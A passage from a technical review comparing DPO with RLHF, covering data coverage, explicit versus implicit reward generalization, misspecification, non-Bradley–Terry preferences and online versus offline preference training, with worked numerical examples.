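The guarantees also assume that a single reward function explains the preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from single-policy coverage alone. A good policy in this setting is one that no other policy beats on average. In their construction, the data cover such a policy with a ratio of at most 2, and the raters' preferences follow one of only two candidate models. Every algorithm still has an error of at least 1/8 under one of these models, however many comparisons it receives.

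### Later theory

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a proof that single-policy coverage is both necessary and sufficient for learning in offline bandit problems with a KL penalty. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier claim that KL is too weak, because "sufficient" means that some algorithm succeeds, which may not be DPO or ordinary RLHF. The standard of success also differs, because these analyses subtract the KL penalty from a policy's score, while Huang and colleagues count only its reward.

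The data must then cover the policy that is best under the KL penalty, and this policy changes with β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), which studies multi-step decisions, makes this dependence explicit in its coverage coefficient. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest rewards, and if these are rare in the data, the coefficient can grow exponentially in 1/β. The weakness of KL then appears in the assumption about the data instead of in the algorithm. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) studies the same question for the forward KL.

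*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends χPO to handle corrupted labels and protect raters' privacy. It keeps the χ² term but replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss on probabilities. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* notes that several recent analyses still assume the reference policy collected the data, but its own analysis allows the two policies to differ.

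## What does a separate reward model add if it is fitted to the same comparisons?

Song and colleagues' case for RLHF assumed that reward scores are bounded and that the KL is measured on fresh responses. Neither assumption implies that a reward model learns more from the comparisons than DPO's implicit reward does. Developers fit both rewards to the same data with the same loss and can start both from the same language model, so it is not obvious what the extra model contributes.

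### Where the two routes coincide

Both methods give the same policy if unlimited comparisons cover every response, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model and the policy can represent any function. Azar and colleagues note that the methods can also agree when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit perfectly.

A shortage of data does not separate the routes by itself. Take a reward model that is just a table, with one number per response and every number starting at zero. A gradient step with learning rate η on one comparison raises r(y_w) by

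ησ(−(r(y_w) − r(y_l)))

and lowers r(y_l) by the same amount. No comparison ever touches the entry for an unseen response, and any other value there would give the same loss. The table is therefore as undetermined on unseen responses as a policy trained with DPO.

The two match at every step if the policy has one independent logit per response and is trained with DPO at a learning rate of η/β². Up to a constant, the implicit reward for each response is β times the change in its logit since the start of training, and each update changes this quantity by exactly the amount above. A separate tabular reward model would therefore add nothing, because stopping its training after any number of steps and then exactly maximizing its reward minus the KL penalty would give the same policy as DPO after that many steps.

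A separate reward model helps only if it generalizes differently from the policy, fits the comparisons less tightly, or changes how the policy is optimized, for instance by scoring new responses.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different reason why the two methods can diverge. They argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the best RLHF policy makes every preferred response more probable than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough. For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer y_1 to y_2, β is 0.5, and the reference makes y_2 100 times as probable as y_1. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of y_1 over y_2 by 4², or 16, so y_2 is still about six times as probable as y_1.

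But the DPO loss, averaged over many raters, is lowest at exactly the same odds. The paper's condition specifies when the KL penalty will preserve a bad ranking, and in those cases both methods preserve it. The paper's formulas for the optimal policy hold whether or not the condition is met. Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO's gradient is small when the reference strongly favours the rejected response, although every pair starts training with the same weight. Their remedy adds constraints to the RLHF objective, which suggests that their complaint is really about that objective.

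### Are reward models underfitted?

When each pair has only one label, an explicit reward model also needs infinite reward differences to minimize its loss. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models never come close to these values in practice, because developers underfit them and often regularize them deliberately. Since the resulting rewards are finite, the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

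Suppose training stops when the reward model scores one response 2 units above another, which corresponds to an 88% predicted probability that the first is preferred. If the reference gives both responses the same probability, the best policy makes the first e^(2/β) times as probable as the second. That is a factor of 7.4 at β = 1 and about 490 million at β = 0.1. Because the reward gap is finite, β again controls how far the KL penalty lets the policy move from the reference, but a small β still allows a very large shift.

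Perhaps more usefully, a separate reward model gives policy training a fixed target. Once the reward model is frozen, longer training brings the policy closer to the optimum for that reward. In DPO, by contrast, the number of updates determines both how confident the implicit reward becomes and how far the policy moves.

Still, DPO training also stops at finite margins, so the argument holds only if explicit models are fitted less tightly than DPO policies in practice. Azar and colleagues offer no experiment on this, and the training settings in other papers give little evidence for it. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit models for one epoch and DPO models for two, but at a fifth of the learning rate. They chose both settings for accuracy on held-out comparisons and report that the two kinds of model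 fitted the training data about equally well. In the summarization experiments of Fisch and colleagues, the reward models were trained for just over six passes through the data and the policies for just over five, again at a lower learning rate.

Neither the number of passes nor ranking accuracy measures how large the reward differences are. Testing the claim would require comparing these differences on the training pairs. Until someone does this, underfitting is a plausible explanation for some RLHF runs but remains unverified for RLHF in general.

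### Ranking unfamiliar responses

Rafailov and colleagues ended the original DPO paper by asking how DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with learning from an explicit reward. Their first results suggested that DPO policies did about as well as policies trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues compared the rewards directly, counting how often DPO's implicit reward and an explicit reward model each rank the chosen response above the rejected one.

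They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on comparisons from five others. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Training data | Same source: implicit / explicit | Other sources: implicit / explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% / 77.7% | 62.0% / 64.0% |
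| HH-RLHF | 72.3% / 71.6% | 63.1% / 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% / 80.5% | 65.4% / 67.9% |

On familiar sources, the explicit reward scored higher in 52% of the experiments, effectively a tie. On unfamiliar sources, it scored higher in over 90% of them, and its average was 1.0 to 4.9 points higher for every combination of model and training set.

Two further settings, both with Gemma-2B, each changed one thing. In one, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but Llama-3-8B models wrote the responses. The explicit reward did better in both. Across all five settings, the implicit reward trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

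The gap is consistent but modest. Explicit rewards lost about ten points on data from other sources and implicit rewards lost about thirteen, so most of the loss from unfamiliar data is common to both.

Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena was an exception. Its implicit reward did slightly better than the explicit reward on two other chat datasets, and averaged 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a test suite for reward models. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

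### Words and meanings

Explicit and implicit rewards built from the same language model generalize differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute this to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model multiplies the network's hidden representation h of the whole response by a learned vector u, so the reward is u · h. An implicit reward is computed by adding up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens and comparing the total with the reference policy's.

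To see the consequence, hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the final layer. One update on a comparison changes the explicit reward of some other response y in proportion to

h_y · (h_w − h_l),

where h_w and h_l represent the chosen and rejected responses. If a paraphrase of the chosen response has nearly the same representation, its reward rises nearly as much, even if the two have no words in common.

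Suppose an implicit reward model is trained on single-token responses, with "Yes" preferred to "No". If the representations are fixed, training changes only the output vectors of those two tokens. The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" may shift, but by the same amount, so the model never learns to rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, accuracy on tokens absent from the training data stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations are well organized.

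For longer responses, the implicit reward can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a chosen response contains "agree" where a paraphrase has "concur", and the model assigns probability 0.5 to "agree", 0.4 to "concur" and 0.1 to "maybe" in both contexts. In the formula that Razin and colleagues derive, raising the probability of "agree" in the chosen response affects "agree" in similar contexts with a coefficient of +0.42, "concur" with −0.48 and "maybe" with −0.18. "Concur" is lowered most because it is the most likely alternative to "agree". Terms from the rejected response have the opposite sign and can offset this effect, most fully where both responses continue the same text.

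In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four agreeing responses and four disagreeing ones, trained four small models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases of the responses. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, while the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

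That is far worse than guessing. Training on the comparisons taught the models to favour agreement in the trained wordings, but it pushed unseen responses the wrong way, towards disagreement relative to the reference policy. The proof cannot account for the full reversal, since it predicts a tie for single tokens and the experiment also trained the hidden representations, but the negative coefficients show how a reversal is possible.

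The effect is weaker on ordinary preference data and depends on what changes. The next table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test comparisons | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
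| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward has a clear advantage when the wording changes but not when the subject does. After training on general chat, the implicit reward was ten points better at ranking math and code, and Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that result. They did rule out two other differences between the rewards, because the gap remained when they trained explicit models on the representations of all intermediate tokens and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

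The two studies disagree on some results. For models trained on UltraFeedback, Lin and colleagues found a gap of under 2 points on data from the same source, while Razin and colleagues found one of over 10. On RewardBench's math and code reasoning problems, Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward ahead by 83.0% to 71.7% with Gemma-2B, the reverse of the math and code result in the table. Different models and training settings could explain these differences. The explicit reward's advantage under rewording therefore looks more dependable than any general claim about unfamiliar data.

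### Is writing harder than judging?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, gives a more intuitive explanation, which is that producing a good answer is generally harder than telling a good answer from a bad one. An explicit reward model only has to judge answers, whereas DPO directly trains the model that produces them. The paper also reports that the DPO objective takes more model capacity to fit, and attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens.

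Razin and colleagues dispute the first part of this. An implicit reward measures how much more probable a response has become than it was under the reference model, so a response can have a high reward and still be extremely improbable. The policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a reward difference of δ without raising the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 22,026. If the reference model writes a correct proof once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could rank every correct proof above every incorrect one and still write a correct proof only once in 45 million attempts.

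An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, confirmed this. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Pythia-1B's implicit reward separated true cycles from false ones in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward. The same model never wrote a correct cycle, even for the networks it had trained on.

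So the difficulty of writing answers does not explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. It could still explain why a DPO policy writes worse answers than an RLHF policy, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. But RLHF also trains a policy to write answers, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why reinforcement learning handles the difficulty better.

The workshop paper's remedy fits the explanation based on wording at least as well as it fits the paper's own explanation. The paper removes the log-softmax, the step that turns the network's raw scores into log-probabilities, and reports a more effective implicit reward. Without that step, raising the score of "agree" no longer automatically lowers the score of "concur". However, the sum of raw scores is not a log-probability, so the policy is no longer the optimal one for the reward it has learned.

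### Copying an explicit reward into the policy

Ordinary comparisons of RLHF with DPO change two things at once, since RLHF has both a reward model and fresh responses. Fisch and colleagues kept the offline data and added only the reward model. After fitting a reward r to the comparisons, they train the policy to reproduce its differences by minimizing

[r(y_1) − r(y_2) − βm]²,

where m is the policy's margin between y_1 and y_2. They call this distillation.

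The loss corrects some of the faults described earlier. If the reward model scores y_1 higher by 1.4, the target margin at β = 0.1 is 14, whichever response the one recorded rater chose. DPO would push the margin without limit toward that rater's choice. IPO would set the same target for every pair, and its targets can contradict each other, as they did when a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. Reward differences avoid this because the difference between a and c always equals the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c. Fisch and colleagues point out that, apart from the scale of β, IPO is the special case in which the chosen response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one has a reward of 0.

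Distillation does not determine how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the pairs. The reward model can score those responses, but the loss never uses the scores. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as RLHF only if the pairs cover every response the policy could give. A reward model makes better coverage practical because it can score any number of unlabelled responses, but they reused the original pairs in their main experiments.

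Some of their variants therefore add a forward KL penalty toward the reference policy. They interpret this penalty as caution about which reward is right. In their runs, it slowed both the growth of the KL and the fall in the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses.

To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues built preference data with a misleading correlation between length and preference. An "oracle" reward model relabelled the TL;DR summaries and later scored the trained policies. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every label still matched the oracle's preference, so the misleading correlation came only from how the pairs were selected. They tuned β separately for each method and training set.

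When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. A variant with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best. When the longer summary won in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without a reward model gave no advantage over distillation, so the reward model seems to matter.

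The single reward model gives the cleanest comparison with DPO because both were trained on the same biased pairs. Its advantage suggests that it learned the length bias less strongly or extrapolated it less far. The five-model variant had an extra advantage because the developers knew which feature was misleading and resampled the data to account for it. The setup may also favour reward models in general. The true preferences came from a reward model, apparently built from the same PaLM 2 network as the ones being trained, and may be easier for another reward model to learn than human preferences.

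Without the artificial bias, distillation kept little of its advantage over DPO. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, single-model distillation beat the SFT model on 65.6% of prompts and DPO beat it on 64.2%. When distillation and DPO were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time. The five-model variant did slightly better, with 49.7% to DPO's 46.9%. These results suggest that a separate reward model helps more when the data is misleading than when it is ordinary.

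### What ranking accuracy leaves out

An explicit reward model does not prevent overoptimization, since RLHF uses one and overoptimizes too. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rates of DPO, IPO and SLiC follow a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to RLHF. The formula gives quality as d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. It predicted win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The fit therefore shows that quality rises and then falls in a similar way with both kinds of training, but it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

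Most of the evidence for explicit rewards concerns accuracy, but in the Pythia experiments the implicit reward's accuracy hardly predicted win rate among models of the same size. The runs at each size may have differed too little in accuracy to reveal a modest relation, but there are also reasons to expect the relation to be weak.

Accuracy measures how many pairs a reward model ranks correctly, regardless of the size of its errors. But large errors can strongly affect the policy, which reweights responses by the exponential of the reward. Suppose 50% of a reference model's responses are good, 49% are dull and 1% are bizarre, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2. It correctly ranks 98% of the pairs that contain one good response, but at β = 0.1 its optimal policy gives bizarre responses 99.8% of the time. Another reward model scores bizarre responses 0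 but scores one in five dull responses 1, the same as good ones. Its accuracy is 90%, counting ties as half, but its optimal policy gives good responses 84% of the time.

Test comparisons also come from a fixed dataset, while a policy's quality depends on the responses it writes. The model that recognized Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but never wrote one is an extreme case. An accuracy gap of 3 points, or even 10, is therefore evidence of which reward ranks such comparisons better, but it does not show that the policy trained with that reward will be better or that it will decline later.

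Lin and colleagues did find a benefit from an explicit reward model when they used rewards to label new data. DPO on UltraFeedback raised Gemma-2B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then sampled eight responses from the model for each new prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one.

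The explicit reward's better accuracy on unfamiliar responses may explain this difference, but separate training may also contribute. The implicit reward came from the first DPO policy, so later policies could only learn that policy's own preferences from it, including its mistakes. Labelling the new responses with the implicit reward of a different DPO model would help show how much of the benefit comes from accuracy and how much from independence.

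## What happens when the model cannot represent the preferences?

More comparisons would ease most of the problems described so far by averaging out noise in the labels, adding evidence about rare responses and fixing some of the values that the loss leaves undetermined. But if no setting of the model's weights fits the preferences, which statisticians call misspecification, some error remains however much data developers collect. Misspecification can arise because the raters follow a true reward that the model cannot express as its implicit reward, or because their preferences do not follow any reward.

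### A true reward that the policy cannot express

DPO's derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real model has a fixed number of weights, so it can represent only some of these distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out what DPO does under that restriction.

A reward function assigns one number to each response, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards of a model with d weights form a surface of at most d dimensions in that space. A language model has billions of weights but far more possible responses, so almost every reward function lies off the surface.

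With unlimited data, DPO picks the policy on this surface that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) KL( p(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_π(y ≻ y′) ).

The sum runs over pairs of responses, n is the number of comparisons of each pair, p is the share of raters who prefer y, and p_π is the share that the implicit reward predicts. If the true reward lies on the surface, some policy makes every term zero, and the counts n make no difference. Otherwise, fitting one pair better means fitting another worse, and the counts determine which pairs the policy gets right.

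The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single weight θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform. Raising θ makes A more probable and B less probable, and C's probability always stays between theirs. The policy can therefore favour A over C or B over C, but never both, although raters prefer both to C.

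| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | θ after DPO | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |

In the last row, most comparisons are between A and C. Raters prefer A to C 73% of the time, so fitting these comparisons raises θ, which also makes B, the best response, the least probable. Multiplying all three counts by a million would not change the policy. If the other two pairs have five comparisons each, the policy becomes worse than the reference once A and C are compared more than 18 times. IPO has the same problem but moves θ only a quarter as far, to 0.10.

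Here raters prefer B to A, yet training raises the probability of A relative to B. This differs from likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's margin over the rejected one still grows. The optimizer did not cause the reversal, because the policy in the table is the exact minimum of the loss.

Coverage does not help either, since the reference policy produces each response with probability one third. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that even global coverage is not enough for DPO. This is compatible with the guarantee of Song and colleagues because misspecification violates their assumption that the learned reward is nearly right on the reference policy's responses.

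### Why a separate reward model can help

RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this failure even if its policy has the same single weight. It replaces the reference policy only if the new policy's gain in expected reward outweighs its KL penalty, so the expected reward cannot fall.

When the policy model is too limited, RLHF can avoid DPO's lasting error only if its reward model can represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both find the best policy when the true reward and that policy lie within their model classes. It treats a strong reward model with a weak policy separately. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives error bounds for both methods when the true reward is not linear in the features that the models use. Each bound has a term that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and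 a term for approximation error that does not.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts the offsets to reward changes that would not alter RLHF's best policy, at least near the reference. In the example, the allowed offsets are those that are equal for A and B. At β = 1, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split exactly into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and an offset of (1.5, 1.5, 0). Because their sum fits every pair perfectly, θ is −0.50 no matter which pairs raters compared most.

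The expected reward is then 1.20, higher than DPO's in either row. At β = 1, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective is at θ ≈ −1.0, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO falls short of this because its derivation assumes a β large enough to keep the policy close to the reference.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on language models. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before preference training. In two smaller models, they varied how many weights were trainable. Accuracy generally rose with that number, and AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last block of the network, or a small add-on to it, was trainable.

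One would expect that pattern if limited capacity hurts DPO. But AuxDPO also beat DPO when all 8 billion weights were trainable and the data covered only about 1,500 prompts. A network of that size could probably fit all of those comparisons, so misspecification probably doesn't explain the gain. AuxDPO may help there because an offset for each response can also absorb a mistaken label that would otherwise change the policy.

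### Preferences that no reward fits

A larger network could reduce this kind of error. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind that a larger network could not reduce, which arises when the preferences themselves violate the Bradley–Terry model.

Under that model, log-odds are differences in reward, which cancel around any three responses:

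(r_1 − r_2) + (r_2 − r_3) + (r_3 − r_1) = 0.

If f(y, y′) is the log-odds that raters prefer y to y′, and a reward function represents these log-odds as differences in reward, then f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) must be zero for any three responses. The converse also holds: if this sum is always zero, one can pick any response y_0, define the reward of each response as its log-odds against y_0, and recover all the preferences.

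Circular preferences fail the test, but preferences with a consistent order can fail it too. Suppose 80% of raters always rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 20% always rank them C, B, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and each preference has log-odds of log 4, or 1.39. The sum around the triangle is 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39 instead of zero. Given the first two preferences, the Bradley–Terry model requires 94% of raters to prefer A to C, because multiplying the two odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1.

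DPO must then compromise, even if its policy can represent any distribution, and the compromise again depends on which pairs the data contain.

| Data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of raters | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fit when all pairs are equally common | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| Fit when A–C is very rare | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Fit when A–B is very rare | 50% | 80% | 80% |

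In the last row, A and B beat C equally often, so the fit gives them the same reward, although four raters in five prefer A to B. An explicit reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss would have the same problem, because it also gives each response a single number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) characterizes when a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences.

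Wills and colleagues measure the violation by squaring the sum around each triangle and averaging over triples of responses drawn from the distribution that produced the data. They call this average the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Bounds on the loss

The triangle-curl limits how low the DPO loss can go. Wills and colleagues define excess risk as the difference in loss between the best model in a class and an ideal predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. Their upper bound on excess risk has two parts. The first depends on how closely the model class can approximate the best-fitting reward function, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The second is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which does not depend on the network's size.

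The lower bound is also proportional to the triangle-curl, so when the triangle-curl is positive, no model in the class can match the ideal predictor. This result requires the true and modelled preference probabilities to stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%, and the bound weakens as that distance shrinks.

In the example with 80% preferences, if A, B and C are equally common in the data, the triangle-curl is 0.43. The upper bound is then 0.018, and the excess risk of the best fit is 0.012. If all probabilities stay between 12% and 88%, the lower bound is only 0.001. For a finite dataset, Wills and colleagues add a third term to the upper bound to account for estimation error. A bigger network lowers the approximation error but can raise the estimation error.

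These bounds apply to the loss. Wills and colleagues connect them to the policy through its preference accuracy, which is how often its implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. A low excess risk guarantees an accuracy close to the best possible. But they caution that good accuracy does not show that the model generates better answers, because the preferred response can become more likely relative to the rejected one while both become less likely overall.

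A positive excess risk does not always lower accuracy. When all three pairs are equally common, the fitted model gets every percentage wrong but still ranks every pair correctly, so no predictor has higher accuracy.

The size of the triangle-curl in real preference data is unknown, and Wills and colleagues leave building an estimator to future work. A direct estimate would need comparisons of all three pairs in a triangle, with enough labels on each pair to estimate its log-odds. Datasets with a single comparison per prompt contain no triangles. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, the case that worried Azar and colleagues, because their log-odds are infinite.

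### Do limited models lean on simple features?

A policy that cannot fit every preference gives most weight to the pairs that occur most often. In language data, this should favour simple differences, such as length, that recur across thousands of comparisons. The length regression from the Pythia experiments offers some evidence of this.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the equation

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = γ · length(y) + error

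to each model's own summaries, and length explained the most variation in the 1B model and under tight KL budgets.

Both findings fit the theory of misspecification if a tight KL budget limits which implicit rewards the policy can reach, as having too few weights does. However, longer responses will tend to have larger log-ratios even if the policy doesn't favor length, because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens and is positive on average on the policy's own responses. This could explain part of the correlation in the regression, but it doesn't obviously explain the differences between models.

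The link between reliance on length and falling quality is weaker. Across model sizes, the 1B model relied most on length and also declined first. But within each size, length explained the most variation under tight KL budgets, whereas quality fell under loose ones. Length could still contribute to the decline, because a policy far from the reference may favour long responses more strongly in absolute terms even if length explains a smaller share of the variation.

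The length correction is a more direct test, and it did not prevent the decline in the 2.8B model. The corrected model did better when Rafailov and colleagues also adjusted the win rates for length, but under tight KL budgets its ordinary win rate was lower than the standard model's. They suggest the correction might have made overoptimization worse. A limited model could have relied on some other simple feature instead of length, but they did not look for one.

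### Is misspecification the same as overoptimization?

Misspecification concerns where the loss has its minimum, while overoptimization concerns how quality changes as training approaches it. Either can occur without the other. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, the policy class is misspecified, yet training on balanced comparisons improves the policy all the way to the minimum. Training on the unbalanced comparisons makes the policy worse from the first step. This is overoptimization by definition, because quality falls as the loss falls, but quality doesn't rise first, as it does in experiments.

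Misspecification can also produce the full rise and fall. Suppose a short, a medium and a long summary have true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, and the reference policy produces each with probability 1/3. The trained policy can change only how much it favours length, so its probabilities are proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(2θ). Raters compare all three pairs equally often, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, and β is 0.1.

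| θ | DPO loss | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.662 | 1.10 |
| 4.26 (minimum of the loss) | 0.651 | 1.01 |

Training first moves probability away from the short summary, which is the bad one, and quality rises. It then moves probability from the medium summary to the long one, and quality falls almost back to where it started while the DPO loss keeps decreasing. RLHF with an accurate reward and the same policy class would stop at θ = 0.84, with an expected reward of 1.15. A larger β would also prevent the decline, because the DPO loss reaches its minimum at θ = 0.426/β. At β = 0.5, training would end before quality peaks.

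This mechanism doesn't require unseen responses, mistaken labels or repeated comparisons, so it could operate within the first epoch, when the best Pythia runs with small β peaked. It would also explain why the smallest model, 1B, declined soonest. However, that model also moved further from the reference model than the larger ones did at the same settings, which could have hurt it for other reasons.

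Models with billions of weights can probably represent the preferences in 92,000 comparisons. But a short training run may use only part of that capacity, and the model may exaggerate common differences before it learns subtler ones. The effect would resemble misspecification, but longer training could in principle correct it, unlike in the three-summary example.

To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to vary the number of trainable weights and measure quality throughout training. If a lack of capacity causes the decline, quality should peak earlier when fewer weights can change, even at the same KL from the reference. Gopalan and colleagues varied the number of trainable weights but reported only final accuracy.

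## Does training on the model's own fresh responses remove the problem?

Developers can also minimize a direct preference objective online. At each step, they sample two responses from the current policy, have a judge pick the better one, and update the policy on that pair. The loss stays the same and only the source of the comparisons changes, so online training is a way to test the explanations for overoptimization.

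### What each explanation predicts

If the decline happens because the loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses undetermined, training on fresh responses should help a lot. A policy that moves probability to a bad response will soon sample it, the judge will reject it, and its probability will fall. The same process corrects a poor response that one lucky label made too probable. It helps less with a good response that one unlucky label suppressed, because the policy now seldom samples it.

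Training on fresh responses should also reduce likelihood displacement, because the squeezing effect is strongest on improbable responses, and a policy's fresh responses consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability.

Training on fresh responses should help less when raters are unanimous, because DPO's optimal margin is then infinite whichever model wrote the two responses. Online sampling slows the approach to that limit, because once the policy gives the better response 99% of the time, only 2% of its sampled pairs contain both responses. But it doesn't change the optimum. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that under the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of online DPO, just as it is of offline DPO.

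Under misspecification, fresh responses can help even though new comparisons do not enlarge the model, because sampling determines which pairs a limited model fits best. In the example with a short, a medium and a long summary, drawing the pairs from the current policy makes DPO settle at θ ≈ 0.78 instead of 4.26, with an expected reward of 1.15 instead of 1.01. As the policy moves toward long summaries, more of its pairs compare a long summary with a medium one, and raters mostly prefer the medium one. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* constructs another misspecified case, in which online DPO finds a better policy than either offline DPO or RLHF.

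Online sampling also restores the KL penalty, because the squared penalty implicit in the loss has the same gradient as the reverse KL when responses are sampled from the current policy. For IPO, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that the expected online update increases the difference between the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself and β times the KL. Online and offline runs therefore differ in both the responses they cover and how well they enforce the penalty, so a simple comparison cannot separate the two effects.

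### One loss, two sources of data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline IPO on four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat from Chatbot Arena. Some of the team also worked on *Generalized Preference Optimization*. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model in place of human raters to relabel the existing comparisons, then trained the 770-million-parameter offline policies directly on these. For the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, on the same comparisons, then used it to label the policy's fresh responses.

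Online training was not guaranteed to do better, because its judge was trained on exactly the same data as the offline policies, and online training added no new preference information.

The team used the golden model to measure each policy's win rate on 2,048 prompts. With both kinds of training, win rates rose with KL and then fell. Online training did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with the largest gains in summarization and helpfulness. The team searched over learning rates, β and training lengths for the offline runs. They used only one setting for the online runs, although earlier work had tuned that setting on the summarization task.

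### Why the gap is hard to explain

Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the gap by saving every labeled pair from an online run and training a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, as expected, since the starting weights and updates were the same. Training on them in random order did little better than training on ordinary offline data, except on the chat task, where the new policy came close to the online result. Performance fell with heavy shuffling but not with light shuffling.

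They conclude that coverage alone cannot explain the gap, so it is not enough for a response to appear somewhere in the dataset. Unseen responses could still be part of the cause, because the saved pairs correct the mistakes of the policy that generated them. A policy trained on the same pairs in another order will make different mistakes, and the saved data may contain nothing that corrects them.

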